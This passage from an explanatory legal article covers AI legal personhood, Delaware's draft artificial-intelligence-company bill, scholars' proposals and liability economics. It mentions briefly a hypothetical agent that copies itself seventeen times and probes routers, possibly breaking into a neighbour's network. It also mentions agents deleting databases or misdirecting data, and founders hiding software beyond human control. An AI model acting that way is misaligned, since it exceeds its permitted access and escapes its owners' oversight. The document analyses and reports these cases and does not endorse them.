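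LoPucki adds that states may not deny entities equal protection of the laws or interfere with interstate commerce, and that Delaware's highest court considers the internal affairs doctrine constitutionally required. A company could raise any of these points against a state that tried to downgrade it. A state would be safer refusing to register companies without people in the first place. That would be closer to LoPucki's ban than to Reyes's spectrum, and the founder could still register elsewhere.

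Reyes offered the spectrum as a guide for lawmakers, not as a draft statute, and a statute could fill some of these gaps. In July 2022, Google dismissed a developer who had raised concerns that a chatbot might be sentient. *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You*, which Reyes wrote afterward, again uses corporate personhood as the framework for thinking about the legal status of AI.

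## Laws, proposals and scholarship, 2022 to December 2026

In her essay for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Reyes made Limited Personhood even narrower than it had been in 2021. She suggested that an Autonomous Entity might be subject to lawsuits and able to buy insurance, but have no other rights. Insurance is a good addition, because a company with no money left is not worth suing. But a business that can't hold money can't pay a premium, so in practice she would have to restore the property rights that her earlier article allowed.

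Bayern continued to defend companies without people. His book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) argued that they are less frightening than they sound and could be useful. In a footnote to *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), he wrote that he does not oppose mandatory rules for the governance of business entities, although his own methods work only where LLC statutes leave governance questions to the founder.

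### Permissions and prohibitions in other states

Wyoming passed a law in July 2021 that lets "algorithmically managed" businesses form LLCs, and Tennessee followed in August 2022 with one for organisations that run on smart contracts. Reyes points out that most DAOs use very passive programs, unlike the chatbot that worried a Google developer.

As first passed, Wyoming's act let an algorithmically managed LLC form only if its smart contracts could be updated. This seems to rule out LoPucki's algorithmic entity, whose software no human can modify. But the act did not require a human to do the updating, so a program able to rewrite itself might have qualified. A later Wyoming statute, in force since July 2024, recognises decentralised nonprofit associations and requires them to have at least 100 members.

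By contrast, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. These laws do little to prevent the arrangement Bayern describes, in which software controls an LLC, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address that arrangement more directly, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. But the internal affairs doctrine might still protect a company formed in another state.

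The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 might have eased LoPucki's detection problem, because it required most small companies to tell the US Treasury which individuals owned or controlled them. A memberless LLC has no owner and perhaps nobody in control, so it would have had trouble completing the report, and the gaps might have drawn attention. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so an American founder who wants to hide software behind an LLC no longer has to file the report.

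### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's project began with a joint resolution that the governor signed on 23 July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resolution directed the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses get temporary relief from some rules. By the end of 2025 the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed her own group to work out a structure, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

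Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. In 2023 he co-wrote an essay in *Science* arguing, much as Bayern had, that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. He and Patibanda-Sanchez now argue that a ban would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give the software a legal identity, so that victims have an entity to sue.

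The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create a new type of legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC and conduct its business. The agent must be software that pursues predetermined goals without routine human supervision, and it must document every action in a signed record. The company may have any lawful purpose except banking, but it must state that purpose when it registers and keep to it.

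Every AIC has exactly one member, who puts in the money, may take profits and owes the company duties of loyalty and care. The member can retrain or alter the agent, and can dissolve the company at will. If the agent stops working, the member has to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. The draft bill is narrower and lets only the member sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights. If a supplier took an AIC's money and delivered nothing, as Bayern had worried might happen with the vending machines, the AIC would depend on its owner to sue.

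#### The supervised trial

Under the draft bill, only entities organised in Delaware may own an AIC during the trial. News reports say that a person or an entity may own one, but that rule is in the permanent part of the bill. During the trial, an AIC may also deal only with other entities, so it could sell software to a corporation but not to an individual.

A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware, would decide which applicants to admit. It would normally have 30 days to rule on an application. Applicants would have to explain the risks, prove that they have enough capital and swear that they can shut the agent down. They could also ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws, but the agency that enforces a law could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still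 apply.

Before any deal, the AIC must tell the other side who its owner is, that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the test, and when the test will end. Each test may last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30 months. The Secretary of State can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. The participant can appeal to the committee, but the draft does not let it appeal the committee's decision to a court.

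The public would see much less than the regulators. An AIC's registration is public and names its member, but the state's freedom-of-information law exempts the application, the periodic reports and the results of any investigation from disclosure. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, treats this as the plan's big transparency question. Outsiders would depend heavily on what the committee chose to include in the final report it must publish on the trial.

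#### Who pays when an AIC does harm

The member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely for being its member. The member is also protected against claims that the AIC was just the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by allowing business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

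Another critic doubts that the shield would work at all. Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, writing on a blog for business-law professors, has questioned whether the AIC would give its owners the protection they expect. (Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.)

The draft bill gives some reason for Lipton's doubt. A member must keep adding capital so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State will set, and creditors may enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 wrecks a customer's warehouse and owes $2 million. On a literal reading, the member must then add at least $1.95 million, which is close to having no limited liability. But under another clause, a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise"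 solely for being a member. A court could follow either clause, so the drafters should choose between them before anyone relies on either.

The draft is clearer about software's knowledge and intent. It presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and intends the consequences a prudent person would foresee. This would help a customer who must prove that the company knew about a danger. It would help less against LoPucki's founder, who gives a program a general goal and leaves it to work out which crimes to commit, because the presumption of intent covers the agent and not its owner. But the owner loses his protection if he should have known that his own conduct was of a kind the law prohibits.

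### How the AIC differs from the scholars' proposals

The founder in Bayern's example could not use an AIC as he used an LLC. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot override this. The draft bill also forbids one AIC from being the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other.

But an ordinary Delaware LLC may own an AIC, and the draft does not require a human to control that LLC. A founder could put two cross-owned LLCs at the top and an AIC underneath. An individual would have to act as the owner's representative, but LoPucki's account of nominee directors shows how easily a founder could hire one. The committee asks about an applicant's key personnel and might notice this arrangement. It would be simpler for such a founder not to use an AIC, since the draft leaves Delaware's existing LLC statute unchanged.

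An AIC is not LoPucki's algorithmic entity either, because its member can change the software. It is less clear where an AIC fits in Reyes's classification. Software manages the company in place of its owner, so ownership and control are about as separate as in the corporations that Berle and Means studied, which were run by professional managers.

An AIC also has broader rights than Limited Personhood would grant. It may do anything "necessary or convenient" within its stated purpose, and the draft places no limits on its constitutional rights. Because an AIC has an owner, it could argue, as Hobby Lobby did, that those rights protect a human being. Reyes wanted statutes to define an activity regardless of the tools used, but this draft defines a company by its use of an AI agent, and a court may dissolve an AIC that goes 30 days without one.

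The draft resolves a problem in Reyes's scheme, which left it unclear who would decide which group a company belonged to. An AIC declares itself at registration and carries the letters in its name, so anyone dealing with it knows what it is. However, the companies that worry LoPucki would not declare themselves.

### Charter competition again

LoPucki might recognise Delaware's financial incentive. The state collects over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, in taxes and fees from the more than two million companies registered there. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" In June Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new entity type would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported.

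Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. Stan (2026) noted in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the scheme had written the case for it with the founder of the firm building it.

Still, Delaware requires an AIC to pay $1,000 a year in tax and disclose its nature to everyone it deals with, and the AIC can lose its registration at short notice. In return, its owner gets extra protection from liability and perhaps some exemptions. The danger LoPucki described would come later, if the trial went well and another state offered the same protection without the committee. Delaware would then have to weaken its safeguards or lose customers. People who wanted weaker safeguards could use the same argument that business will otherwise go offshore.

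On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, TechSpot reported. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. A federal rule would stop states from undercutting one another, but the Cayman Islands could still undercut them.

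The proposal was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. A state representative on the subcommittee expected lawmakers to take it up in 2027. The proposal needs votes from three-fifths of the elected members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Thin companies and shared defects

In 2026, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank wrote a paper criticising AI companies on economic grounds. He asks who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm. He treats legal personhood as a grant of limited liability, and asks when it leaves owners with enough reason to be careful. Solum (2026) published the abstract on 9 November in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* and highly recommended the paper.

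Zucca first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose an owner runs a risky business through one company with $1 million in capital. If he splits it into ten companies with $100,000 each, an accident in one costs him a tenth as much, and the victim collects a tenth as much. A capital requirement for each company does little if the owner can choose the number of companies. LoPucki had worried that copies would help software survive a ban. Zucca shows that they also help ordinary owners avoid paying victims.

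Zucca then considers many entities running on the same model. One defect can make all of them fail on the same day, so an insurer cannot rely on the unaffected ones to pay for the others. The model's developer has most of the power to prevent this, but under current rules pays for only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles loans and sells them on. Such banks must keep at least 5 percent of the risk, but he calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay.

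Zucca also does not think insurance-style capital rules would solve the problem. Under a 99.5 percent standard, an insurer holds enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A shared failure rarer than that hardly affects the calculation, so the developer gets almost no reward for preventing it. Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

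Delaware's draft does neither of the first two things. It sets capital requirements for each company separately, does not limit how many AICs one member may own, and has no special rule for the developer of the underlying model. The omission matters less during the trial because the committee could refuse an applicant who split one business into twenty companies. It would matter a great deal if Delaware later made the AIC a permanent form that anyone could register.

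Zucca's argument also bears on whether the law can deter software, which LoPucki doubted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that coherent AI entities will respond rationally to incentives such as liability. Its opening scene, set in 2030, shows how hard it may be to direct those incentives at the right AI. A man lets an agent fix his slow internet connection, and it makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents to probe the routers. If one of them broke into a neighbour's network, he might not know which. A company would at least identify the responsible party, but a lawsuit would do little to deter even a rational company that holds only $100.

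Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would go further than Delaware. He argues that once an AI system has self-awareness and agency of its own, the law could make it a legal person directly, without a company, able to serve as a director, partner or member. Bayern's method needs neither that advance in software nor that change in law. Rhee's proposal also depends on a judgment about machine minds that Bayern and Delaware's drafters both avoid.

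### AI agents at work in 2026

Reyes's argument that programs need people to patch them is weaker than it was in 2021. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that her agents can write about 10,000 pieces of code in a few minutes, work that might take her a couple of years. A software engineer on her team warned that an agent can also delete a whole database or send data to the wrong people. A founder therefore has less need for a person to write patches, but still has good reason to have someone monitor the software.

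AI agents have also started to run businesses. Since April 2026, an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the employees at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, according to Quinn. Luna is similar to Bayern's vending program. The shop is an experiment to see how much of a retail business AI can manage. Luna does not meet LoPucki's definition, because its makers have not put it beyond human control.

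Another agent, Manfred, formed its own company in the spring, according to its developer, Justice Conder. TradeBytes' *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* (2026) reported that Manfred had an insured American bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which would let it hire staff and make payments. But Conder signed as the company's guarantor, according to the blog Rentier Digital, so he has to pay if Manfred breaks a contract. Bayern's method was meant to remove this kind of limit on an agent's independence.
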